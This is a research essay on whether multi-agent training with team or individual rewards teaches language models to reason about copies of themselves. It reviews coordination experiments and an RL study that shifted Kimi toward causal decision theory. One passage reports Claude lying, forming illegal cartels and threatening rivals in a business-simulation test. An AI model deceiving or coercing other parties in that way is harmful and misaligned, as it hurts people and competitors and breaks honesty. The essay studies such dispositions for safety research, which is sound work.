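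### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about training than about how their agents run. An Anthropic engineering post, for example, describes sixteen Claude instances building a C compiler together. Zhang reviewed public material up to 4 May 2026 and found that neither company had disclosed whether it trains its agents to coordinate.

Anderson's report on deference suggests that OpenAI's subagents learn from some kind of training. It doesn't show whether they learn from a team reward, as Redwood Research assumes, or from examples of good subagent behaviour. It also leaves open whether the orchestrator and subagents share weights during training.

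The research system Anthropic described in 2025 had a larger model leading subagents running a smaller one. If Anthropic had trained that team jointly, the subagents would have been copies of one another but not of their leader. Anthropic was describing the product, though, and may have trained the agents in a different arrangement.

Other companies' publications show which methods are available, but not which one a rival uses. Moonshot froze its subagents, while researchers at Ant Group contributed to both M-GRPO and LEAD-RL, in which subagents learn. Among the 84 works that Zhang catalogued, 10 use a shared reward, 15 a hybrid of several kinds, 7 a reward for orchestration and 4 individual rewards. Many of the rest are benchmarks or older theory and don't propose a reward. The catalogue is a selection, so the counts are only a rough guide to what researchers do, and even less reliable for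 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Where a push towards reasoning about copies can arise

A team reward's updates can favour reasoning about copies only if an attempt includes at least two trained instances with the same weights and the joint result affects the credit each receives. In the table, "yes" means that a design meets both conditions. The strength of the effect depends on the tasks and may be close to zero if the orchestrator divides the work cleanly.

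| Design | Weights in training | What the subagents' updates depend on | Can the push arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm | Trained orchestrator, frozen subagents | Nothing, as they receive no updates | No |
| WideSeek-R1 | One model for all agents | The team's score | Yes, among all agents |
| MATPO | One model as planner and worker | The team's score, according to Wu and colleagues | Yes, among all agents |
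| LEAD-RL | One model for all agents | The team's score, filtered by a judge | Yes, but weakened |
| M-GRPO | One model for the main agent, another for all subagent calls | 40 per cent team correctness, 50 per cent own quality, 10 per cent format | Only among subagent calls, and weakened |
| Maths and programming teams, one adapter | One adapter for all roles | The team's score | Yes, among all agents |
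| Maths and programming teams, separate adapters | One adapter per role | The team's score | Only among instances in the same role |
| OpenAI Codex, Anthropic Claude Code | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

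## Whether predicting a copy from oneself helps a team

Even when all team members share the trained weights and the score, training will strengthen reasoning about copies only if that reasoning raises the score. Whether it does depends on how much an instance can learn about its copies from itself, and on whether the task requires them to act alike or differently.

### How much one's own choice reveals

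Copies of a model sample their choices separately, so in the twin prisoner's dilemma, an instance's choice is evidence about its copy's choice only if the instance is unsure of the probability of cooperating that they share.

Let *m* be the cooperation rate that the instance expects on average, and *v* the variance of its beliefs about the rate. If it cooperates, its estimate for the copy rises to *m* + *v*/*m*. If it defects, the estimate falls to *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*). The gap between these estimates is

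*v* / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

The denominator is the variance of a single choice, so the gap is the share of that variance that comes from not knowing the rate. With an individual reward and the earlier payoffs, EDT recommends cooperation only if the gap is larger than one half. The table applies this test to the earlier beliefs and to one more, the Jeffreys prior.

| Belief about the shared rate | Gap | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting | EDT's advice |
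|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 70% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Defect |
| Every rate is equally likely | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Defect |
| Rates near 0 and 100% are likelier (the Jeffreys prior) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| It is 0 or 100%, with equal chances | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |

The size of the gap needed depends on the payoffs. Let *D* be how much better defecting is on average if the player's choice is no evidence of the copy's, and *M* how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection. Under EDT, the player should cooperate if the gap exceeds *D*/(*D* + *M*). Both are 1 in the game above. If cooperating still lost the player 1 point but gave the copy 5 instead of 2, *M* would be 4, and the gap would only have to exceed one fifth.

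The gap shrinks with experience. If an instance begins by thinking every rate of cooperation equally likely, and then sees *k* earlier choices by its copies in the same situation, the gap is 1/(*k* + 3). After ten choices it is 1/13, so cooperating would be worthwhile only if it gave the copy more than 13 points for every point the instance gave up. An instance that knows its own habits better can therefore predict a copy better by self-simulation, but its own choice adds less to the prediction. In a real team the prompts also differ, which probably makes a subagent's choice on one batch even weaker evidence of what its neighbour does with another.

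Under a team reward, agents don't need this evidence to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can matter when a team is stuck on the worse of two conventions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for such cases. An agent considering a change of strategy assumes that each other agent will make the same change with probability *s* and will otherwise keep its current strategy. This gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium when *s* is 0, while at *s* = 1 each agent picks the best rule for everyone to follow.

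In the earlier coordination game, both players get 2 points for matching on *a* and 1 for matching on *b*. If two copies have learned always to choose *b*, a causal reasoner will keep choosing *b*. Under the definition of Kundu and colleagues, an agent expects 2*s* points from switching, where *s* is the probability that its copy switches with it, so it switches once it thinks *s* is above 50 per cent. In this game, predicting a copy from one's own choice could earn a team more than causal reasoning does, even if the causal reasoner's beliefs are accurate.

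### Dividing tasks between copies

Predicting a copy from oneself is much less useful when the copies need to do different things. Suppose two subagents must each pick one of two tasks without communicating. If both pick at random, they cover both tasks half the time. Three subagents choosing at random among three tasks cover all of them 22 per cent of the time. Ten subagents cover all ten tasks only about once in 2,800 attempts, although they cover six or seven on average.

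A shared preference makes this worse. If each of two copies picks the task listed first 80 per cent of the time, they cover both tasks in only 32 per cent of attempts. Inferring the copy's choice from one's own doesn't help, because an instance's preference for either task is evidence that its copy prefers the same one. Self-simulation doesn't help either if nothing distinguishes the two. An instance that predicts its copy will take the first task should take the second, but the copy makes the same prediction and also switches. The best rule they can share is for each to choose by tossing its own fair coin.

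Numbering the subagents solves this problem, as it did the library one, because each can take the task with its own number. Self-simulation is enough to find the rule here, since an instance can predict what it would do if it were number two.

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a forum post, turns the contrast between acting alike and acting differently into an objection. In its first game, a player and an exact copy each choose heads or tails, and each gets a point if they match. The player reasons that the copy will do whatever she does, picks heads for some silly reason, such as that it comes first alphabetically, and wins. In the other game they get a point each only if they differ. By the same reasoning every definite choice loses, so she tosses a coin and wins half the time. (If the copies also share their random numbers, she never wins.)

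These are the same game with different names for the options. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns matching into differing. Renaming options makes no difference in classical game theory, but superrational reasoning earns a full point when the players must match and half a point when they must differ.

The post accepts the reasoning in both games but complains that superrationality, which people expected to yield a tidier game theory than the classical one, yields a messier one on this point. Some commenters are less surprised by the result. In distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines at once, reaching agreement and breaking symmetry are separate problems, and a method that solves one may not solve the other.

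Another comment points out that if players can see their numbers, player 1 can choose heads and player 2 tails. The reply is that twins who can see their numbers needn't act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. This is a problem for teams, because the numbers that let subagents divide up their tasks also weaken each one's reason to think the others will choose as it does.

The objection is weaker for language models than for perfect copies. Their instances sample independently, so the case in which the player never wins doesn't arise. If they can exchange even one message, they can use a commenter's procedure, in which each flips a coin *n* times and the one with the smaller resulting number takes the first role. With ten flips, they tie about once in a thousand attempts. The option names are also ordinary words, and a model may be more likely to choose some than others, so copies can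 often match without reasoning about each other.

### Copies playing without communication

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of a model coordinate in a single round without messages. They had 13 models play about 53,000 games and told every instance that the other players were running the same model. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers. The other eleven have published weights and between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

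A score of 0 means that the players did as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, where both use the same strategy. The best possible joint outcome scores 1 and the worst scores −1. In a simple matching game, both players choose at random in that equilibrium, so two copies that favour the same action will score above 0 without reasoning about each other. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels to control for a preference for the option listed first. But if both copies see the same order, that preference still makes them match.

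In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds. It scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and "battle of the sexes", in which the players want to match but prefer different options. The smaller models mostly beat the equilibrium in games that rewarded matching, and two of them reached 0.7 to 0.9 in some games. When the players had to choose different actions, several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. Among the smaller models, the larger ones didn't do consistently better.

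The two hosted models' success at choosing different actions needs an explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna's score in the anti-coordination games, inferred by elimination, was at least 0.86. Two players who use the same rule to choose between two actions will match at least half the time, so a score that high suggests that something distinguished the instances. The paper describes querying them "as Players 1 and 2", but its discussion attributes the smaller models' failures partly to the lack of any player index. If the prompts did show player numbers, the stronger models may have used them to choose different actions, as numbered subagents could.

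In every condition of the study, the models were told that their counterparts ran the same model. The study therefore can't show whether the models did well because they knew this or would have made the same choices anyway.

The team games are closer to a group of subagents. Two teams of two or three copies played each other, and a team's result depended only on how many of its members chose each action. Sinishaw and colleagues left out the two hosted models because each trial needed four to ten calls, which would have been too expensive. With two actions, all eleven remaining models scored above 0 in a game that rewarded both teams if each reached a target number. None scored above 0 in a "best shot" game, where the highest effort can help everyone but each member's effort reduces the payoff. That game is the closest to the earlier example of ten subagents each deciding whether to check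 a library.

With three actions, performance fell sharply. Most models scored between −0.07 and −0.26 in nearly every kind of game. Only DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B kept a clearly positive score in any of them, with 0.21 and 0.24 in the game with target numbers. According to the paper, each extra action multiplies the ways teammates might split across the actions, which makes it harder to form beliefs about them. The results are evidence against the idea that copies coordinate well merely because they are copies, but they are weak evidence about the much larger models that laboratories run in teams.

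In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) distinguished shared habit from deliberate coordination. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a letter and nine other things. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another participant, and others were rewarded for differing. The table shows how likely two participants were to give the same answer.

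| Pair | Any valid answer (%) | Reward for matching (%) | Reward for differing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |

Copies match each other's answers far more often than people do, but most of this comes from habit, since they already agree 58 per cent of the time when they have no reason to. Rewarding them for matching adds 14 percentage points. Some of that increase looks like reasoning about what another player would find obvious. The models named the letter E in 8 per cent of their answers when any letter would do, but in 50 per cent when they had to match. Their use of the number 1 rose from 6 per cent to 79 per cent.

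When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, copies did worse than any other kind of pair. They seemed to understand the task, because their written reasoning was mostly about finding obscure answers. But a third of all the letters they named were Q, so copies often chose the same obscure answer. Reasoning models did better than the rest. The rate at which copies gave the same answer ranged from 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

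The models had plenty of other answers available. Ballestero and colleagues asked each one to list 100 valid answers, or as many as there were, and then pick from the list at random. Two copies following this instruction agreed 12 per cent of the time, less than half the rate of copies that were trying to differ, but perfectly random picks would have agreed about 2 per cent of the time. When one copy followed this instruction and the other had only been told to differ, they agreed 4 per cent of the time, the same rate as two people. Giving the copies different instructions reduced agreement more than having both reason about how to differ, much as an orchestrator does better by assigning batches to its subagents.

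More reasoning doesn't reliably help with matching either. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on the multiple-choice coordination questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as the Amsterdam participants but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixture. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120B didn't clearly improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse. It often wrote a long argument and then made an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so choosing the first one works only if the partner sees the same order.

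### What changes when a model knows its partner is a copy

If reasoning about copies helps, a model should coordinate better when it knows its partner is a copy. Ballestero and colleagues tested this by changing one line of the prompt. The line described the partner as another language model in the main experiment, and as an identical copy or another person in two further conditions.

| Change from the main experiment | Agreement when matching pays | Agreement when differing pays |
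|---|---|---|
| Partner is an identical copy | +1.7 points (standard error 1.4) | −2.0 points (2.4) |
| Partner is another person | +0.9 points (1.1) | +1.2 points (1.5) |

On average, both effects of the copy condition are in the helpful direction, but they are small and neither is statistically significant. However, models without built-in reasoning, which were worse at differing to begin with, improved significantly at it once they knew they were facing a copy.

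The information did change what the models wrote. In the copy condition, they more often discussed randomising when they had to differ, and more often argued that one choice was uniquely natural when they had to match. But this reasoning mostly left their results unchanged. The result was worse in Hayler and colleagues' signalling game. When told that its partner was identical, GPT-5.2 stopped paying for certainty and then sent a signal that carried no information.

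Both of those experiments rewarded the players for a joint success. Kundu and colleagues instead used the prisoner's dilemma with individual payoffs, where a causal reasoner defects whatever it believes about its partner. They told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs, from 0 to 100 percent, and took ten samples at each level. Each payoff was one point higher than in this section's first table, so a model that treats the percentage as the gap should cooperate above 50.

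Eight of the nine models defected almost every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity. GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random throughout. Six of the other eight cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. The change was sharpest in Gemini 3 Flash at high reasoning effort, which switched at 50 per cent, the point the calculation predicts. When the researchers raised the benefit of a partner's cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma switched at 10 to 30 per cent, again roughly as predicted. Signs of superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning, while concern for the players' total payoff stayed rare.

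This is good evidence that several models can infer a partner's choice from their own and act on the inference. The other two models' results show that the same information can also lead a model to defect. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated up to 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. In one transcript at 100 per cent, it reasoned that defection was the better choice whatever the other player did, that an identical reasoner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. It correctly predicted its copy's choice from its own reasoning, but then chose the best response to that prediction, as a causal reasoner would.

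Larger groups were harder for the models. In a public goods game with three players, Claude never contributed, and DeepSeek and Gemma contributed no more than 42 per cent of the time at any level of similarity. Only Gemini contributed often, starting at 60 per cent similarity. Kundu and colleagues suggest one reason is that at 50 per cent similarity, the chance that both other players contribute is only 25 per cent, but a player doesn't need both. A player loses half a point by contributing, after its own share of the return, and gains half a point for each other player who contributes. Contributing is therefore worthwhile on average once similarity exceeds 50 per cent, the same threshold as with two players. Models may find this even harder with nine partners.

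The models also cooperated on weak evidence of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing the two players' answers on a particular benchmark. The choice of benchmark made little difference, and Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated those scores as noise, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, instead of the percentage by which they matched, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

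A stated percentage also differs from shared weights. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that cooperation depends on whether a model predicts that its partner will reason to the same conclusion, not on whether the partner is the same model. If an orchestrator tells its subagents that they all run one model, their behaviour may therefore change less than expected.

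### Predicting oneself in another situation

Unlike players in a symmetric game, each subagent in the malaria search would have to predict what it would do with a neighbour's prompt rather than its own. Binder and colleagues tested a similar ability in *Looking Inward* (October 2024). They trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether their answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first from examples of its behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it drew on information the examples didn't contain. But this failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in training. The models are also now two years old.

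Predicting a copy from itself helps a subagent only if it beats a simple guess. Suppose its neighbour files borderline trials by print date 80 per cent of the time. A subagent that always guesses print date will be right 80 per cent of the time. Self-simulation can't do better if the other 20 per cent comes from random sampling, but if it comes from the neighbour's instructions, as in the earlier case of the database that lists only online dates, a subagent that knows about those instructions could be right nearly every time. So self-simulation helps most when copies' situations differ in ways that they know about. But an orchestrator would have to pass that information on, and it could just as easily tell both subagents which date to use.

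Only one of the two subagents should also adjust to what it predicts the other will do. Suppose both would include a borderline trial by default. Each predicts that the other will include it, so each leaves it out, and the table omits the trial. They need a rule about which one gives way, and a number in the prompt would again be enough.

Kundu and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence about self-prediction. They showed five models another model's answers and reasoning on a benchmark and asked how similar the other model was to them. The judging model couldn't see its own answers, so to judge well it had to work out how it would have answered. Its ratings were almost always high, between 62 and 99 per cent, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models' actual answers agreed much less often. The ratings fell when the judge saw the answers without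 the reasoning, which suggests that a well-written explanation made the other model seem more like the judge than it was.

Overestimating their similarity to others helped the models in the experiment. When they played the prisoner's dilemma, models given their own ratings from this benchmark averaged 1.62 points, while those given the measured agreement averaged 1.02. Mutual defection earns 1 point and mutual cooperation earns 2. But a model that overestimates its similarity to others will also cooperate with partners that don't reason as it does, and those partners can exploit it in a game with individual payoffs.

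## Whether training in games with copies changes how a model reasons

Kundu and colleagues tested models as their developers had released them, so their results can't show how a model came to reason about copies as it does. The most direct evidence on that is *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, published in August 2026. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, in games against copies of itself, then asked it about decision theory. Kimi learned to defect, and its stated opinions moved towards CDT. But each instance played for its own payoff, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about team rewards.

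### Thirty-two games

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single-round game between the model reading it and another instance of that model given the same prompt. Twenty-one present the game as a story, such as two captains fishing the same lake for one season or two satellites sharing a radio link. Three just ask for a symbol. The other eight hide the choice in a small task. In one, each copy writes a haiku, and the payoffs depend only on whether each haiku mentions a river. The prompts avoid words like "prisoner", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

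Sixteen prompts use the payoffs given earlier, in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 points. In the other sixteen, that player gets 10. Four of these also tell Kimi that its choice has no direct effect on the other player's and that the two choices may differ. The researchers chose prompts on which Kimi's initial rate of cooperation varied.

At each training step, Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt, 512 in total. An attempt's score was the average payoff its action would earn against the other 15 attempts in its group. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate in a game with the smaller temptation. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages 0.47 points. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so the update makes the cooperators' transcripts less likely and the defectors' more likely. Pairing the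 attempts at random would have given a noisier signal. In a group of four with two cooperators, for instance, the cooperators might be paired with each other, and that update would favour cooperation.

The researchers trained an adapter and left the rest of Kimi unchanged. They stopped after 70 steps, when training had converged. By then Kimi had made about 36,000 attempts.

Defecting attempts score higher even before the algorithm subtracts the group's average, which counts against one commenter's view that the result was inevitable because the method rewards a model for doing better than its peers. The researchers expected Kimi to learn to defect, partly because of the work of Bell and colleagues. They wanted to know whether this would also change what Kimi said about decision theory in general.

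### Kimi's reasoning at steps 1, 35 and 70

The note includes Kimi's full reasoning about the two market stalls at three points in training. At step 1, Kimi begins with the standard argument for defection and predicts that its copy will see it too, which would leave both with 0. It then uses superrationality to argue that its copy will give the same output. It considers whether different random seeds could make the outputs differ, decides that "same weights" strongly implies the same output, and holds its price.

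At step 35, the model makes the same choice. It considers the causal argument for cutting the price but replies that "there is no unilateral switching" between perfectly correlated players, and it describes outcomes in which the two stalls choose differently as effectively unreachable.

At step 70, Kimi cuts its price. It still notes that the other vendor is the same model reading the same sheet and predicts that its copy will reason as it does, which leaves both with 0. But it now treats the copy's choice as something its own choice can't affect. It considers the argument that it should hold the price because its choice could influence the other player, but rejects this because the two choose simultaneously.

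On this prompt, Kimi replaced inference from its own choice with self-simulation. It still reasoned about its copy, so a researcher who only counted mentions of copies in its reasoning could miss the change.

Three transcripts are a very small sample. Kimi's reasoning seems at least as confident about cooperating at step 35 as at step 1, even though training was half over by then. Kimi may have taken longer to change on this prompt than on others, or the attempt at step 35 may have been unusual.

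Kimi's argument for cooperating at steps 1 and 35 also contains a mistake. It assumes that two instances with the same weights and prompt will almost certainly make the same choice, but its attempts in training were independent samples. If 12 of 16 attempts hold the price and 4 cut it, two attempts picked at random will differ 40 per cent of the time. Kimi may therefore have learned that its choice is weaker evidence of its copy's choice than it had assumed, which can lead an EDT reasoner to defect too. In the step 70 transcript, however, Kimi doesn't mention sampling and gives the causal argument instead. This suggests that Kimi changed how it views the choice, not just its estimate of the correlation. One useful test, proposed by a commenter, is to repeat the training with prompts that explain exactly how the researchers compute the score.

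Two commenters who discuss FDT think it, too, probably recommends defecting in this set-up. Their case is stronger in the sixteen games with the larger temptation. If both copies cooperate with probability *p* in those games, each earns 9*p* − 8*p*² points on average. Always cooperating earns 1 point, while cooperating 56 per cent of the time earns about 2.5. A reasoner who chose one rule for both copies would therefore defect in almost half of its attempts.

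### What carried over to Kimi's opinions

In a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as its favourite decision theory after training as before. When it chose another theory, it usually chose FDT or UDT rather than EDT.

The researchers also used DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands the subject and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. These answers can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither.

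Of Kimi's 130 attitude answers, 24 moved from EDT-only to CDT-only, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from neither to CDT-only. The researchers report a net shift of about 32 per cent of the answers that had been EDT-only, which implies that the number of EDT-only answers fell from roughly 69 before training to 47 after.

Most of the 24 questions don't look like the training games. Only 3 are prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involve a predictor, 8 involve several parties, 3 are abstract, and 3 are stag hunts, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. The training games closely resemble Newcomb's problem, so it isn't surprising that the change extended to predictors. The benchmark gives much weaker evidence of a change on abstract questions. Three abstract answers moved towards CDT, but the only two answers that moved towards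 EDT were also abstract, so the net change was one. The claim that Kimi's abstract views changed therefore depends mainly on the question about its favourite theory.

Kimi still understood the theories after training. It answered just under 90 per cent of the capability questions correctly, and any decline was hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

Further questions tested how stable its new opinion was:

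| Question and answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in this game? Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that LessWrong users favour one-boxing, do you agree more with EDT or CDT? CDT | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? Yes | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

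The answers in the first two rows are inconsistent after training. Most LessWrong users think that cooperating in this game is rational, so a model that considers it irrational should say that the forum recommends irrational behaviour. The researchers read Kimi's reasoning and found that it seemed to persuade itself to agree with the forum. Its new opinion evidently depends on how someone asks the question, so training doesn't seem to have given Kimi a settled view about rational choice.

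Other results suggest that training mainly made some of Kimi's existing arguments more common. Kimi dismissed LessWrong's users as amateurs in an earlier trial run, but the untrained model sometimes wrote similar things. On the question about one-boxing, slightly more than half of the untrained model's pro-CDT answers contained a hostile claim about the forum, compared with slightly more than a third after training. Claude Opus 5, which compared passages without knowing where they came from, rated those from pro-CDT answers as less positive about LessWrong, both before and after training. Among answers that reached the same conclusion, training had no clear effect on the ratings. Kimi gave pro-CDT answers about twice as often after training, and these often included negative remarks about LessWrong.

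One commenter suggests this may happen because fine-tuning works somewhat like giving a model evidence about what sort of reasoner it is. If the model keeps defecting against copies, it becomes more like the reasoners who do that in its pretraining text, many of whom accept CDT. Another commenter thinks Kimi may simply associate CDT with whatever looks like defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Either mechanism could also work in reverse under a team reward.

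### Limits of the experiment

The researchers designed the experiment to show the effect with as few resources as possible, and they don't know how large it would be in practice. They think it very unlikely that a laboratory would train a released model on games that so closely resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma. More realistic tasks would probably push towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, though a laboratory might train on many more of them. Further training might also easily reverse the effect. The results come from one final model, although the earlier trial run produced broadly similar results. Without a control run using a different reward, it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from rewarding defection and how much from training on so many of these games.

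Some evidence suggests that training can change how a released model treats other agents. Anderson reports that Claude lied to others, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without them. However, this is evidence about behaviour, and a model can exploit its rivals without having any view about copies of itself.

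The researchers suggest that a red team could look for realistic training methods that make models favour CDT, while a blue team tries to prevent this. The blue team could train or instruct the model to choose the policy it would selfishly want every instance in its position to follow. According to the note, such a model would always cooperate in the experiment's games, so training would have no defections to reinforce. That is true of the sixteen games with the smaller temptation, but in the others the best such policy is to defect 44 per cent of the time.

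The note discusses the same problem for a temptation of 4 points. The best policy is then to cooperate 75 per cent of the time, which earns each copy 1.125 points on average instead of 1. But the attempts that defect score higher than those that cooperate, so training would make defection more and more common. One solution is to give the model a tool that draws random numbers, so that it could defect only when the number is above a threshold. If it always followed this rule, training would include no attempts that gained points by breaking it.

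The blue team could also try inoculation prompting, which here means telling the model to use CDT during the training games so that it associates this reasoning with the instruction and doesn't use it elsewhere. This could backfire by making the model reason causally more often during training, which would then reinforce that reasoning. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* describes an inoculation experiment on a different kind of bad behaviour, in which a random string worked about as well as a real instruction. When the inoculation prompt was present, the model behaved worse than it would have after ordinary training on the same data. An instruction to use CDT might similarly produce a model that reasons causally whenever a prompt resembles the training games.

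### The missing run with a team reward

The researchers expect a team reward to reinforce mutual cooperation in a standard prisoner's dilemma, but a brief search found no published experiment that repeats Kimi's training with one.

Half of the existing prompts would be unsuitable for this experiment. When defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points, the two copies earn 9 points in total if only one cooperates and 2 if both do. A team reward would therefore train Kimi to cooperate about 56 per cent of the time. Mutual cooperation would give the highest total only if defecting against a cooperator earned less than 3 points.

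The experimenters would also have to decide what to tell Kimi about its payoff. If they tell it that each copy receives the total, cooperating adds a point whatever the other copy does, so Kimi can cooperate for purely causal reasons. If they describe individual payoffs but reward the total in training, Kimi scores well only by acting against the causal argument. The second version would put more pressure on Kimi to change how it reasons, but it is less like training a team of subagents that all know they share a goal.

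A fair comparison would start at least three runs from the same model, with the same prompts and the same number of attempts. One would use individual rewards and another a team reward. The third would reward something unrelated to the partner, such as choosing whichever option the prompt lists first, with the order shuffled. The third run would show how much Kimi's opinions change just from training on these games. Kimi would also need to defect fairly often at the start, since a group of attempts produces no update if Kimi cooperates in all of them.

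A forum post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, describes a method that would allow a more detailed comparison. When OpenAI trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, a setting called "team spirit" determined how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average instead of its own result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). In the prisoner's dilemma with the smaller temptation, a player loses 1 point by cooperating but raises the average by half a point. Training would therefore favour defection at settings below two thirds and cooperation at settings above it. If Kimi's opinions follow from its behaviour in the game, training should increase its support for CDT at the lower settings and reduce it at the higher ones.

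The transcripts would matter as much as the choices. If a team reward reinforces reasoning about copies, Kimi should infer the copy's choice from its own in more of the attempts where it cooperates, and its opinions should move away from CDT. If training produces cooperative habits instead, Kimi should cooperate more while its opinions stay the same. Its reasoning might become shorter or refer to helping a partner.

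### What stronger models say about decision theory

Stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, describes a near-perfect trend on DTBench in which models that do better on the capability questions have attitudes that agree with EDT more often. By contrast, if individual rewards in multi-agent training make models favour CDT, and laboratories use a lot of them, newer models should favour it more.

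A model can agree with EDT on this benchmark without accepting EDT. FDT gives the same answer to nearly all the questions, and Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. In a comment on the review, one of the benchmark's developers examined the 33 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen were partly about something else. For example, one asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model could give that answer whatever decision theory it preferred. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the other 17 questions, and FDT departs from the ordinary form of EDT on only 2. So in most cases where Opus 4.7 departed from EDT, it wasn't choosing FDT instead.

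Less formal tests have had similar results. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, one-box in Newcomb's problem and choose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends both choices. But many defenders of EDT deny that it forbids smoking in realistic versions of the problem, so these results don't show which theory the models follow.

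A commenter on the Kimi note suggests two possible explanations for why the trend runs against what training should produce. Either laboratories' training doesn't reward causal behaviour, or models' answers about decision theory don't match how they act. One of the benchmark's developers replied that companies probably don't yet do much of the relevant kind of multi-agent training.

Public information is reasonably consistent with that reply if "relevant" training means training in which instances have separate payoffs. Anderson notes that the only multi-agent training that laboratories have publicly described is for subagents. OpenAI confirms that it trains systems of agents that "can communicate on the same task via a collaboration tool". Such training gives the agents little reason to defect against one another, and if it uses a team reward, it could even push models away from CDT.

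However, the trend is weak evidence for such a push. A user who tested then-current models in June 2025 found that all of them already one-boxed, so later training can't have created that preference. Stronger models may have learned more from the arguments for one-boxing in their training data. A commenter also suggests that laboratories' training may favour FDT directly, by accident or on purpose.

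It is harder to test whether models' stated views match their behaviour, because DTBench measures only their answers. Kimi's opinions and choices moved in the same direction, so the two are probably at least partly linked. But its answers about LessWrong show that the wording of a question can easily change a stated view. Mallen predicts that reward-seekers will probably behave as CDT recommends, which a model could do while praising FDT. A commenter wants a benchmark of models' actual decisions, and predicts that stronger models' choices will resemble those FDT recommends.

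### Two reasons to cooperate with a copy

Even a benchmark of decisions could be misleading if it recorded only whether models cooperate. A model that cares only about its own points may cooperate because it infers from its own choice that its copy will choose the same. Or it may cooperate without this inference because it counts the copy's payoff as its own. In the standard game, cooperating loses the model 1 point and gains the copy 2, so a model that values both equally would cooperate even if the copy's choice were fixed.

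The table compares two models, each with only one of these reasons. One counts its copy's payoff, reasons causally, and places no value on the payoffs of other companies' models.

| Situation | Expects its copy to match, wants its own points | Counts its copy's payoff, takes the copy's choice as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game, simultaneous choices | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The copy has already cooperated, and the model knows this | Defects | Cooperates |
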